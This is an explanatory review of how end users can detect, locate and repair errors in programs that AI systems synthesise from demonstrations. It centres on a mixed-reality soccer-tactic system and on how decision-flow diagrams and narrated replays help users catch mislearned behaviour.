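# Explaining AI-written programs to end users through diagrams and narrated replays, and whether users catch the errors

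## Why the user has to check a program that an AI wrote

Program synthesis means automatically constructing a computer program from a statement of what it should do. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Program Synthesis*, the first synthesisers, in the 1960s, needed a complete specification in formal logic, which turned out to be as complicated to write as the program itself. Later systems accepted input from people with no training in logic. In programming by example, the user gives a few inputs and their corresponding outputs. In programming by demonstration, the user performs the task, and the system writes a program that can repeat it, even in somewhat different situations. The best-known product of this work is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. When a user types the first names next to a few full names, FlashFill finds a small text-processing program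 that produces those entries and runs it on the remaining rows to fill in the column.

Large language models now write programs from ordinary sentences, and some also accept video and recorded speech. This has made programming possible for end users, the people a program is for, who know the task but do not read or write code. They cannot check a synthesised program by reading it. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) reports that even people who can program gain little confidence from doing so. Researchers have therefore tried drawing the program's logic as a diagram and running the program in front of the user with a commentary. Some such check is needed because of a property of examples that better synthesisers can reduce but cannot remove.

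### One demonstration, many programs

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, imagine a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photo collection except her own. She edits one photograph as an example. A program that recognises Alice and blurs everyone else reproduces her edit exactly. If Alice is the only person smiling in that photograph, the only blonde and the one furthest to the left, three other programs also reproduce it: one that blurs everyone who is not smiling, one that blurs everyone who is not blonde, and one that blurs everyone who is not furthest to the left. On the next photograph, the four programs may give four different results.

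In general, the demonstrations are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a situation and each y is what the user did in it. A program P fits the demonstrations if P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. H is the set of programs that fit, and U is the set of programs that act as the user intended. Under the definition in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025), P is correct if and only if it belongs to U. But the synthesiser has no access to U and can test only whether P belongs to H, which is usually far larger. In the test problems of *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017), hundreds or thousands of programs matched the starting examples, even when the search went no further than the known length of the target program. Another demonstration removes from H only the programs that disagree with it. If Alice edits a second photograph in which she is again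 the only one smiling, the program that looks for smiles still fits.

The synthesiser must therefore use something other than the demonstrations to choose a program from H. Traditional synthesisers rank the candidates and prefer the simplest or the most likely, as the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) explains. The simplest program may not be the one the user wants. In a scenario from Zhang and colleagues, a data scientist wants a pattern that matches comma-separated numbers. All her positive examples contain the digits 8 and 9, and all five patterns she gets back look for an 8 or a 9. Language models choose programs that resemble their training data, and they still have to choose when the user describes the task in words. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this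 can mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A language model typically writes the program that keeps one copy, and that program runs without errors even if the user meant the other.

A program can fit all the demonstrations and still fail on a new case. Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) allow a rough count of how often this happens. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, had an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, write a program after each of 344 attempts at such puzzles. Ninety-eight of the programs reproduced every demonstration, but 22 of those, more than a fifth, were wrong on the new grid. The true share of wrong programs is probably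 higher, since a program that handles one new grid may still fail on another.

In some puzzles, it is even unclear what would count as failure. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes one whose demonstrations are three-by-three grids. Each row has one grey cell, whose position decides the row's colour. One published tool for generating further examples keeps to three columns. Another allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row by the region that holds the grey cell. Both rules fit the demonstrations. Beger and colleagues tested programs written by five leading models from earlier in 2026 on the wider variants of the puzzles, and only about 3% were right. It would be harsh to call this a failure of the models, because nothing indicated that their programs would have to handle those variants.

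### Who is in a position to judge

In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) used the term "machine-learned program" for the set of rules that a spam filter, recommender system or similar software derives from one person's habits. They argued that only that person can judge whether the program is correct. The specialist who wrote the learning algorithm cannot fix its mistakes, because the algorithm produces a separate program for each user and nobody can go through them all. Yet the software of the time let users do little more than flag mistakes. They could mark a message as spam but could not explain why the filter had been wrong.

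The argument about spam filters also applies to language models. Lahiri restates it by separating specification from verification. A specification states what a program should do, and verification checks that the program does it. Software can do the verification, in favourable cases with a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. But the proof is of little use to the user if the specification is wrong, and Lahiri writes that only the user can judge whether it is right.

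*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares corrections from a person with corrections from a second AI, using a robot arm whose programs a language model writes. After a run, either a human expert or a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) supplied a correction in words, and the system rewrote the program. The researchers then ran the final programs ten times on each of eight tasks. The programs with human corrections succeeded more often on six tasks and equally often on two. They closed a drawer nine times out of ten, against four for the programs the model had corrected, and put an apple and bread into a bowl eight times, against none. This supports keeping a person involved only indirectly, because the person was an expert and the researchers had fixed in advance what counted as success, so the experiment mostly measured skill at diagnosing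 failures. A better model could diagnose failures as well as the expert and still not identify which of two successful behaviours a particular user wanted.

Kulesza and colleagues give the end user the authority to judge, but users can judge badly. Zhang and colleagues describe Peridot, an early system that asked users to confirm each inference it had drawn. Its users tended to answer yes to every question.

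### A soccer tactic and five ways to get it wrong

*Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that illustrates the difficulty end users face. The 20 participants were competitive soccer players who did not program. Each wore a mixed-reality headset, which added virtual players to the real lawn, and acted out a tactic while explaining it aloud. A vision-language model used two of these narrated demonstrations to write a program that controls an avatar, a virtual stand-in for the participant.

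In one of the tactics, the player moves to the side of the field to lure a defender away and receives a pass from a teammate. If the defender follows, the teammate is free and the player passes back. If the defender stays with the teammate, the player shoots. The program that Kim and colleagues print for this tactic amounts to the following:

1. Move to either side of the field, to a spot that the teammate's pass can reach.
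2. Wait until you have the ball.
3. Wait until the lane to the teammate or the lane to the goal is clear.
4. If the lane to the teammate is clear, pass. Otherwise, if the lane to the goal is clear, shoot.

"You have the ball" and "the lane to the goal is clear" are preconditions, conditions that must be true before the program takes the next step. The pass and the shot are branches, alternative paths that the program follows depending on which preconditions are true. Even this short program includes a choice that the player didn't specify. It tests the lane to the teammate first, so the avatar passes whenever both lanes are clear, a case that neither of the quoted narrations covers.

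Participants scored the first versions of their programs against a checklist of task requirements, and the average was 70%. The model, which Kim and colleagues list as OpenAI 5.0-mini, was a small one, and newer models may well do better. The ways of going wrong are not peculiar to it, however. Mislearned behaviour, meaning behaviour that differs from what the user meant to teach, falls into five kinds:

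- A dropped constraint is a condition that the user meant and the program lacks. One player moved to the side while staying near the teammate with the ball, but spoke only of moving to the side. The model picked up the words and missed the nearness, so the program allowed any position on that side, including one by the goal and far from the teammate.
- A wrong threshold is a condition of the right sort with the wrong number in it. A defender who is "too close" has to become a defender within so many metres, and the model must infer the figure from the demonstrations. If the player has two metres in mind and the program has five, the avatar reacts too early.
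- A missing branch is a situation for which the user has a plan and the program has none. A player who demonstrates only the pass may get a program without the shot. Of the ten participants with the weaker programs, four had not allowed for more than one outcome in their teaching.
- An unwanted extra branch is a path, or a step along a path, that the user does not want. Kim and colleagues give the example of a player who finds a movement towards the goal in the program and objects that the avatar should simply shoot or pass back. The user's own instructions can be the source. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, describe a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. The robot meets the patient in the hallway, carries on to the empty room, and then comes back.
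- A deadlock is a halt that occurs because none of the preconditions the program is waiting for becomes true. If a defender manages to block both lanes for good, step 3 never ends and the avatar stands there with the ball.

These kinds of error overlap. A program that waits for the defender to come within one metre will deadlock if the defender always stops two metres away. The user sees the program halt, but the cause is a wrong threshold. A deadlock is also the only kind of error that software could recognise without knowing what the user wanted, and Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write routines that look for it. The user still has to decide which precondition should change.

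Some evidence suggests that wrong rules tend to leave things out. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers people gave to ARC puzzles, then used a language model to search for altered versions of the correct program that produce exactly those answers. On the puzzles with hand-written reference programs, the altered versions were 19.1% shorter on average, compared with only 5.2% when the same search targeted right answers. LeGris and colleagues also found a tendency to simplify in AI reasoning models. If that tendency carries over from grid puzzles to soccer, dropped constraints and missing branches should be common. But the search could never lengthen a program, so the result is not evidence that unwanted additions are rare.

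### Detecting, locating and repairing

A user detects an error by noticing that something is wrong, locates it by identifying where in the program it is, and repairs it by getting the program corrected. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants could comment on their programs, and the model then attempted a repair. For seven of the 20 participants, the program improved neither in its behaviour nor in its agreement with the decision flow that the participant had sketched. The reasons that Kim and colleagues give for these seven show how a user can succeed at one of the three tasks and fail at another.

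Four of the seven had programs that deadlocked. A motionless avatar is easy to notice, but the system did not indicate which precondition was blocking it, so these participants had detected an error that they could not locate. Two participants knew precisely what they disliked, the curvature of the avatar's running path, and said so. The library of actions from which the model builds its programs had no means of producing the path they wanted, and no description, however exact, would have helped. In two cases the repair itself did the damage. Participants gave feedback that relied on what they had taught earlier, while the model no longer had the recordings of that teaching, and it deleted branches that they wanted to keep. One of them finished with a remark to the effect that they could stop there. The model took this as part of the tactic and cut the program short. (The causes add up to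 eight because they overlap.)

Users can also fail to detect an error, and then none of the later steps begin. The program for the lure picks the avatar's destination at random from the region it permits. If the program is missing the constraint about staying near the teammate, it will still sometimes send the avatar to an acceptable spot, and a user who sees only those runs won't see an error.

Users can also repair a program without locating the error. A FlashFill user who sees a wrong entry can type the right one, which the synthesiser takes as a further example. *Interactive Program Synthesis* notes that this suits people who care only about the results on a few rows, since they can check every row. Users can't check a soccer tactic this way, because it has no such list of cases. What counts as a repair may also change as users work. Kim and colleagues had to ask participants to keep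 their feedback consistent with their first demonstrations, even if they had since thought of a better tactic.

For all three tasks, the end user can look at the program's structure or its behaviour. Kulesza and colleagues note that professional programmers do both, inspecting code and testing it on data, and that end users rely heavily on the same two strategies. A decision-flow diagram can show the structure, with actions as nodes and the preconditions for moving between them as arrows. To see the behaviour, the user can watch a replay of the learned program running, which may include narration that explains what the program is doing and why at particular moments. The diagram shows all the branches at once, including those that rarely run, but a node labelled "move to the side" looks the same whether the avatar will stop beside the teammate or thirty metres away. The user can see that distance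 in a replay. But each replay follows only one path through the program, and Kim and colleagues expect that users with only replays would have to watch too many of them to cover every branch.

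## Turning a demonstration into a program that can be shown

Kim and colleagues generate both the decision-flow diagram and the replay from the program, so users can inspect only what the program represents as distinct parts. If the system stored a tactic as a list of recorded positions, there would be nothing to put in the diagram's nodes. The system therefore has to convert a player's running and talking into named actions joined by explicit conditions, and each stage of the conversion can lose something the player meant.

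### From the lawn to an annotated transcript

The researchers scripted the behaviour of the virtual players, which the participant sees through a Meta Quest 3 headset. The participant moves among them on foot, but passes and shoots by pressing a button on a hand controller. Kim and colleagues chose buttons because vision-language models still had trouble recognising complex physical actions, whereas a button press records exactly what the participant did and when. There is no button for a feint, so the model can detect one only from the video or the participant's words.

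During the performance, the headset collects video from a virtual camera, a timed log of actions, and a transcript of the speech with a time for each word. The software uses these times to merge the log into the transcript. When a player says to move to either side of the field, the software inserts the coordinates of the spot the player marked. It also notes the teammate's pass at the point in the transcript when it arrives, and the player's shot beside the words about shooting. Phrases such as "like this", which mean little in text alone, are now linked to a place or an event.

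The software also draws a grid over the field in the video, labels the players and adds arrows to show which way they face. It then keeps only as many evenly spaced frames as the model can take in. The model therefore receives a run as a series of separate positions and has to work out the movement between them.

Putting so much into words was probably sensible. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 12 language and vision-language models, the newest from late 2025, write programs for robot arms. The models did worse when they received raw camera images between attempts than when they received text output alone. They did better when a vision-language model first described in words what had changed in the scene. These images showed the results of the models' own programs, not a person's demonstration, so the finding applies only loosely to demonstrations.

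Tabula, an earlier system, uses fixed rules where the soccer system uses a model. Stegner, Hwang and colleagues gave this handheld tool to 21 people in *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (2024). Users speak a command and sketch a path on a floor plan. Suppose a user says to put the groceries in the kitchen and draws a line to the garage and then to the kitchen. The robot can't put down what it hasn't picked up, so Tabula adds a step for grabbing the groceries in the garage. It then looks up the kitchen's containers in a prepared list and chooses the cabinets. If Tabula adds an unwanted step, a programmer can trace it to one of these rules. A vision-language model can handle much freer speech, but nobody can trace its additions this way.

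### The language and its library

The vision-language model receives the annotated transcript and the video frames from both of the player's demonstrations, along with a library of permitted functions, documentation for the Scenic programming language, and an example program to imitate. The model writes a single function, which the system pastes into a file that already contains the field and the other players.

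In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) designed the language for training and testing machines such as self-driving cars. A single Scenic program can describe a range of situations. For example, one line can place a car somewhere between 20 and 40 metres ahead, and each run will then use a different distance from that range. Before the headset study, *Scenic4RL* (2021) had already used the language to generate soccer situations in which AI players could train. In the headset system, the ranges cover the differences between a player's two demonstrations. The program generates new runs that vary roughly as the player's own did, rather than playing back either demonstration.

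Scenic has only general geometry built in, so anything specific to a subject comes from a library. The soccer library's actions are moving or dribbling, passing, shooting, and prompting a teammate to pass. Its conditions cover who has the ball, how far apart two players are, their horizontal or vertical position relative to each other, and whether there is a passing lane between them. Members of the research team who had played competitive soccer wrote these functions, which the model may combine but not add to.

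Each function has a description of how the model should use it. For the distance condition, the model must choose two objects, decide whether the distance between them should be below, above or between certain limits, and infer those limits in metres from the demonstrations. The description forbids coordinates, so the model must name a player or object instead. A rule such as "within ten metres of the teammate" still makes sense when the teammate stands somewhere else, while a fixed spot may not. But a spot that a player marks can be near the teammate, to the left of the defender and some distance from the goal all at once, and the model must decide which of these relations the player cared about.

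### The lure as a state machine

Kim and colleagues have the model organise the function as a finite state machine, which is always in exactly one of a limited number of states and moves to another when a condition holds. Here each state is an action, and the conditions are the program's preconditions.

The machine is hierarchical, so a state can contain a smaller machine. The state for moving to the side, for example, contains a MoveTo action and a Wait. The avatar goes from MoveTo to Wait when it reaches its destination or when a termination condition becomes true during the run. The second transition is an interrupt, which stops the run wherever the avatar is. Suppose the termination condition is that the avatar has the ball. If the teammate passes early, the avatar stops and starts looking for a clear lane. Without the interrupt, it would first finish its run to the side of the field,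 even if the goal were open.

Fremont and colleagues explain that Scenic advances time in small steps and checks the conditions of all active interrupts at the start of each step. The phrase "do this until that" is shorthand for an interrupt that cancels the action for good. Other interrupts only pause the action, so a car following a lane can brake for an obstacle and then continue. Cancelling is the right choice for the lure, since an avatar that has received the ball has no reason to resume its decoy run. The choice is less obvious in other tactics. A player who says "if the defender comes at you, stop" has not said whether the avatar should start moving again once the defender retreats.

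Kim and colleagues' printed program for the lure is simpler than their drawing of the state machine. Both of the program's waits have an "until" condition, but the run to the side has none, so this avatar always finishes the run before it responds to anything else. A player would notice the difference only in a replay where the ball arrived early.

### How the avatar chooses where to stand

The player in the lure says only to move to "either sides of the field", but the avatar needs a specific destination. The library's conditions can supply one because each has two forms. The program's preconditions use the first form, a test that is true or false at the present moment. The second form is a map that gives each cell of a grid over the field the probability that the condition would hold if the avatar stood there.

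The program combines maps cell by cell, using these rules:

- A AND B is A × B.
- A OR B is A + B.
- NOT A is 1 − A.

It then divides every cell by the total so that the cells add up to 1. This gives a probability distribution over the field, and the program draws the avatar's destination from it at random.

For the lure, the program needs a place to the left or right of the defender with a clear passing lane from the teammate. In an invented example with three places, the first two are on the left side of the field, one near the teammate and one near the goal, and the third is in the middle, behind the defender. "To the left" has the values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for these places, and "to the right" has 0, 0 and 0.1. Adding them gives "to the side" the values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2.

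| | Side, near the teammate | Side, near the goal | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing lane clear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| To the side | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Product of these two | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Probability after normalising | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Near the teammate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product of all three | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.018 |
| Probability after normalising | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

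With the first two conditions, the avatar almost never goes to the middle and goes to the two places on the side equally often. Adding "near the teammate" makes it go to the place near the teammate in 88% of runs and the place near the goal in 10%.

This is essentially what happened to the player whose program lacked the condition about staying near the teammate. That program corresponds to the upper half of the table. About half of its runs would look right, and the rest would still match everything the player had said.

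The library has a distance condition, and one more use of it would have sufficed, but the model failed to infer that it was needed. The player's words pointed directly to "to the side", whereas only the movement showed that the player stayed near the teammate, and it also showed many other regularities that did not matter. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) gives some reason to expect such failures. The models it evaluated were well below people at judging physical dynamics and human goals from video, and extra training on real scenes narrowed the gap without closing it. Stronger models have appeared since that result was published in January 2026. But, as with Alice's photographs, even a model that read movement perfectly could not tell whether the player stayed near the teammate on purpose or by chance.

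The arithmetic also produces effects that a user could mistake for errors in the logic. Conditions combined in this way act as weights, so they do not rule anything out. Even with all three conditions, the program sends the avatar towards the goal in one run out of ten, and a player who sees that run may wrongly report that a condition is missing.

On a real grid, the number of cells matters too. Suppose ten cells count as near the teammate, with a product of 0.729 each, and sixty cells lie further along the side, with 0.081 each. The totals are 7.29 and 4.86, so the avatar would run to the far region 40% of the time. To prevent this, the probability of counting as near has to fall sharply with distance. How sharply it falls depends on the average and standard deviation that the model sets for each distance limit, neither of which the player specifies. With an average of 10 metres and a standard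 deviation of 2, a spot 14 metres from the teammate has about a 2% chance of counting as near. With a standard deviation of 8, the chance is 31%.

The rule for OR is flawed too, because it can give values above 1. If two conditions both have the value 0.9 in some cell, their OR is 1.8. Normalising corrects this if it is the last step, but a NOT applied before it gives 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which cannot be a probability. In ordinary logic, "not (A or B)" means the same as "not A and not B", but here the second form gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Two programs with the same description in words can therefore contain different maps.

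### What a fixed library makes possible and what it rules out

The library supplies the terms used in every later explanation. The diagram can have a node labelled "pass to the teammate" because the library has a function for passing. If the model had to build the pass from basic motor commands, the program would be much longer and its parts would mean nothing to a soccer player. Fu and colleagues give a robotics example in which a model needs a whole block of code to do what one ready-made function does.

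Their experiments also suggest that ready-made functions make programs more reliable. On seven tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill, the models' average success rate rose each time the researchers gave them more help, from basic commands without examples to high-level functions with perfect information about the scene. But Fu and colleagues add that high-level functions limit what a program can express. With basic commands, the models could write routines that the high-level library lacked, such as trying a second way of finding an object when the first one failed. When the models could try repeatedly and receive descriptions of the results, they did about as well with basic commands as with high-level functions.

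In the soccer system, two participants ran into this limit when they wanted the avatar to run in a curve. The movement function takes a destination and plans the best path to it, and no setting changes the path's shape. Kim and colleagues defend the ban on new functions as a way to keep the model from inventing faulty ones, but they conclude that developers will have to keep extending the library as they learn what users need. A new subject also requires a new library. In a trial with three people, the researchers kept the method of generating programs but replaced the soccer functions with ones for a factory, such as picking up a box or checking whether a worker has raised a hand.

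When a user wants something that the library lacks, the model writes the closest thing it can, and the result is as tidy as any other program, with no visible gap. *DiPRL* (2026), which trains agents whose decision rules are short programs, describes the same risk. Its language has only if-else choices, so for a task that needs loops, the method may produce a program that is easy to read but not the best one. Claims that programs are readable often rest on what their designers intended. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) attributes the advantage of programs to the freedom to choose a language that people find easier to understand, and *DiPRL* leaves to future work whether people do understand its programs better.

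More recent systems can add commands to the library. *SkillComposer* (2026) turns parts of accepted robot programs into new commands that later programs can reuse. This makes the programs shorter, but a new command can only be built from existing ones. For example, it might approximate a curved run with several short straight runs.

*RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also has an AI coding agent write the basic actions. Given one video demonstration, the agent splits the task into phases and infers a goal and a success test for each. It rebuilds the scene in a simulator and revises its code until the code passes the tests in both the rebuilt scene and altered versions of it. The researchers tried the finished programs in 50 new scenes for each of eight tasks that involved pushing, flipping or toppling objects. The programs succeeded in 76% of cases on average, compared with 15% for the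 coding agent from *CaP-X*.

A system like this could presumably write a function for a curved run, but it would not have prevented the missing condition in the lure, because the agent also derives the test of success from the demonstration. If the agent overlooks that the player stayed near the teammate, it will leave that condition out of both the program and the test, and the program will pass. The new functions also need explaining. In *RAPID*, flipping an object means searching for the motion with the lowest cost, where the agent has decided what counts as a cost. A user could not learn any of this from the label "flip" on a node. Liu and colleagues measured how often the programs worked but did not test whether end users could follow them.

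### The alternative without a program

Kim and colleagues could have avoided the library by training a neural policy, a neural network that turns observations directly into movements. The best-known kind in robotics is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Such a network could learn to produce curved runs from enough examples, without anyone defining a curve. But its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which stands for "the lane to the goal is clear", so there would be no nodes or arrows to draw. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the mechanisms inside these models are still largely a black box.

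A program can be readable without performing worse. Liu and colleagues also ran their system on LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in which object positions or instructions differ from the usual ones. Depending on the setting, its programs succeeded in 53% to 100% of trials, while the best neural policy in the comparison, π0.5, succeeded in 0% to 38%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the coding agent could practise in one scene for each task and the neural results came from an earlier paper.

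Researchers can now recover part of what a neural policy represents. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to separate a policy's internal activity into features, then matched the features to a list of concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". When a robot closes its gripper short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether it misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the feature for closing is active but the feature for being near the bowl is not, the method reports a premature decision to close.

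To check that the policy uses such features, the researchers forced individual ones to stay on while the robot moved. In one policy, this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts, raising the share of steps in which the robot moved in the direction named by the concept from at most 25% to at least 92%.

This gives a neural policy something like a narration but not a decision-flow diagram, because the features show what the policy represents during a particular run, not what it would do in other circumstances. The method also depends on a list of concepts that Ahmed and colleagues choose before they examine the network, and a feature that matches none of them gets no name.

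## Drawing the program as a decision-flow diagram

Kim and colleagues do not set out how they convert a program into a diagram, but the conversion can follow simple rules, because every program is a state machine. Each action, including waiting, becomes a node, and each precondition for leaving an action becomes an arrow to the next one. For the lure, these rules give five nodes joined by four arrows:

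| From | Precondition on the arrow | To |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the side | You have arrived | Wait for the ball |
| Wait for the ball | You have the ball | Wait for a clear lane |
| Wait for a clear lane | The lane to the teammate is clear | Pass to the teammate |
| Wait for a clear lane | The lane to the goal is clear | Shoot |

The diagram leaves out what happens inside an action, such as the arithmetic that picks a destination. When the user clicks a node or an arrow, a description appears that explains, without code, the reason for the step and the logic behind it.

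The players saw the diagram on a laptop before they saw any replay. To report a fault, a player chooses "Annotate", clicks the relevant nodes or arrows, which turn yellow, and says aloud what should change. The marks tie the comment to a particular part of the program, so the player can say "you don't need this" without describing what "this" is. Marking works less well when something is missing, because a player who wants another branch has to mark the node it should start from and describe the rest.

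### Which errors a player can find in the diagram

An extra branch is the easiest of the five kinds of error to find, because the unwanted path appears on the screen. If the program for the lure also sent the avatar towards the goal after it received the ball, the diagram would have a sixth node. A missing branch changes the diagram too; without the shot, only one arrow would leave "wait for a clear lane". But the player has to remember the shot to notice that it is missing, and someone who overlooked the second outcome while teaching may well overlook it again while checking.

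The arrows also let players compare the program's preconditions with their own words. The player whom Kim and colleagues quote said to pass back if the opponent comes after you. The program instead tests whether the lane to the teammate is clear. Both conditions usually hold at once, but a defender can come after the player while still blocking the lane. A player who reads the arrow can decide whether the difference matters.

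A node may not show that a constraint is missing. In the program that lacked the condition about staying near the teammate, the first node would still read "move to the side". Clicking the node helps only if the description lists every condition on the destination, and even then the player has to notice that an otherwise correct sentence leaves one out. The diagram also hides wrong thresholds, since an arrow labelled "the defender is too close" looks the same whatever distance the program uses.

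The diagram only partly reveals deadlocks. It shows each wait and the preconditions that would end it, but not whether any of those preconditions will ever be met. A careful reader could find the deadlock in the lure by asking, at each wait, what the avatar does if none of the arrows applies. Adding an arrow labelled "neither lane is clear" that leads back to the same node would make that case visible to other readers.

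The conditions on two arrows can also both be true. The program for the lure passes when both lanes are clear, but two arrows side by side do not show that passing takes priority. The designer could label the second arrow "the lane to the goal is clear and the lane to the teammate is not". This would make the diagram exact but the label longer, and a program with many branches would need many such labels.

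### How the players read their diagrams

Sixteen of the 20 players told Kim and colleagues that the decision flow was easy to understand and debug. One compared it to "if-then" and liked that it was "logically laid out". The other four had trouble understanding it, and one said it was confusing at first to tell the arrows from the nodes. This confusion is serious because a node is an action the avatar takes, while an arrow is a condition that must be true. Someone who mixes them up could read the condition "you have the ball" as an instruction to win the ball.

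Five of the 20 players found the diagrams difficult to interpret as they became more complex, even though the tactics were small, with checklists of only three or four requirements. Kim and colleagues also report that the diagrams often contained redundant nodes and arrows. They expect the problem to get worse with more complex activities or more agents.

All these figures come from interviews in which the researchers asked directly whether the decision flow was easy to understand. A player could find a diagram easy and still misread it, and the researchers would not have learned this from the interviews.

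### Predicting a car from a tree, a text or code

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested people's understanding by having them predict what a program would do. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a small set of rules, at most three tests deep, and each participant saw these rules in one of four formats:

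- a decision tree, which the reader follows from the top, taking one branch or the other at each test until reaching an action
- a paragraph of text, generated from the tree with a template
- a simplified text, with plainer wording and indentation
- a program, written as a set of if-else statements

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. The video ended in a crash for some and at a finish line for others, although the same rules controlled the car in both. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each one, they predicted the car's next actions from five options and rated their confidence. Finally, they repeated the four predictions with the explanation in front of them and filled in a questionnaire.

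With the tree, people got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than with the basic text, after an adjustment for how well they had done without any explanation. Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b

Each sum runs over the four clips. The subscript a stands for answers after the explanation and b for answers before it. δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. A person who is fully confident of a wrong answer and then, with the explanation, fully confident of the right one gains two points on that clip. The tree scored 2.5 points higher than the simplified text, and the if-else program 1.4 points higher. The four formats contained the same rules, so the difference must come from the presentation. The tree probably did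 better because readers can follow one path and ignore the others, while readers of the text have to find the sentences that apply.

In the questionnaire, however, people rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, even though it had helped them less. The questions included whether the format would improve their performance. Each person saw only one format, so nobody directly chose text over a tree. People rated the tree and both texts as easier to use than the program, with no reported difference between the tree and the texts. No format had a significant effect on trust. Watching the car crash worsened people's attitude to it but did not affect how well they predicted.

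Tambwekar and Gombolay report that people with little computing experience had "relative prediction scores" 2.16 points better with the simplified text than with the tree. The journal article repeats the wording and figures of the preprint, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), so it does not clarify what "relative" means. The phrase can hardly mean that these people predicted better from text. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience. If the other 185 had done 2.16 points better with text, the 46 would have had to do about 21 points better with the tree to produce the overall result, and the largest possible difference is 16.

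More plausibly, the tree's lead was 2.16 points smaller among the inexperienced. This would fit Tambwekar and Gombolay's summary, in which text does worse relative to trees and programs as experience grows. The size of the lead that remains for inexperienced people depends on whom the 2.5 points describe. If they are an average over everyone, inexperienced people still did about 2.1 points better with the tree. If they describe only the experienced, the remaining lead is only about 0.4 points. The first reading is more likely, because if the tree had given inexperienced people no advantage, the 46 others would each have had to get six more predictions right with it, which is impossible when there were only four. So the tree probably helped non-programmers too, though less than it helped people who were used to reading code.

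Participants' comments suggest what help they still needed. One reader of the tree said it drew attention to the other car that mattered most in the AI's decisions. Another, whom Tambwekar and Gombolay quote only in the preprint, struggled with the tree and wished the video had shown the rules through "animated instructions". The if-else program often discouraged and confused people with little programming experience, and one participant called it "functionally useless".

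Readers have to do more with the soccer diagrams than with the highway tree. The car starts again from the top of the tree at every decision, so a reader only needs to know the current traffic. The avatar in the lure acts differently in the same situation depending on which step it has reached. For example, it ignores a clear lane to the goal while it is still waiting for the ball. A player also has to judge whether the rules match what they intended the avatar to do, whereas the highway participants had no intentions of their own and only had to work out what the car would do.

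### Whether the picture matches the program

A diagram that software draws from code by fixed rules may leave things out, but it cannot contradict the code. That guarantee is lost when a language model draws the diagram. *Cocobo* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for programming service robots in which GPT-4 converts the code into a flowchart and, when the user edits the flowchart, converts it back into code. Because the full data for the flowchart proved too long and complex for GPT-4 to write reliably, the model writes a short description in Mermaid, a text language for diagrams, and ordinary scripts turn that description into the flowchart.

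The nodes in Cocobo contain plain sentences. To change the robot's behavior, a user can rewrite a sentence and press "Sync Change", and the language model updates the code. This lets people without programming knowledge edit a program directly, which the soccer diagrams do not. But a sentence can describe the code accurately and still omit something the code does. The user can compare the flowchart with a written explanation, but the model writes that too, so it may omit the same thing. Running the program on the robot is a more independent check. Ge and colleagues measured how usable the system was, not how often the flowchart and the code disagreed.

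Sixteen people with limited programming experience each wrote three robot programs with Cocobo. All finished, ten within the time limit. Twelve found the flowchart intuitive, while three found it challenging without basic programming knowledge. One participant could not tell what the system had changed after an update. Cocobo also has a function, much like the yellow marks in the soccer system, that lets the user select nodes, get an explanation of them, and ask for a change. Only four participants used it, and the rest did not find it particularly helpful. Most of them could make the same changes by talking to the system or editing the flowchart, so marking may matter more in a system with fewer alternatives.

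*GenComUI* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later system from the same group, shows changes more clearly. Its robot draws the task on a map of the building while the user is still describing it, using arrows for routes and icons for actions. New steps fade in and deleted ones fade out. At the end, the robot narrates the whole task and highlights each step on the map as it describes it.

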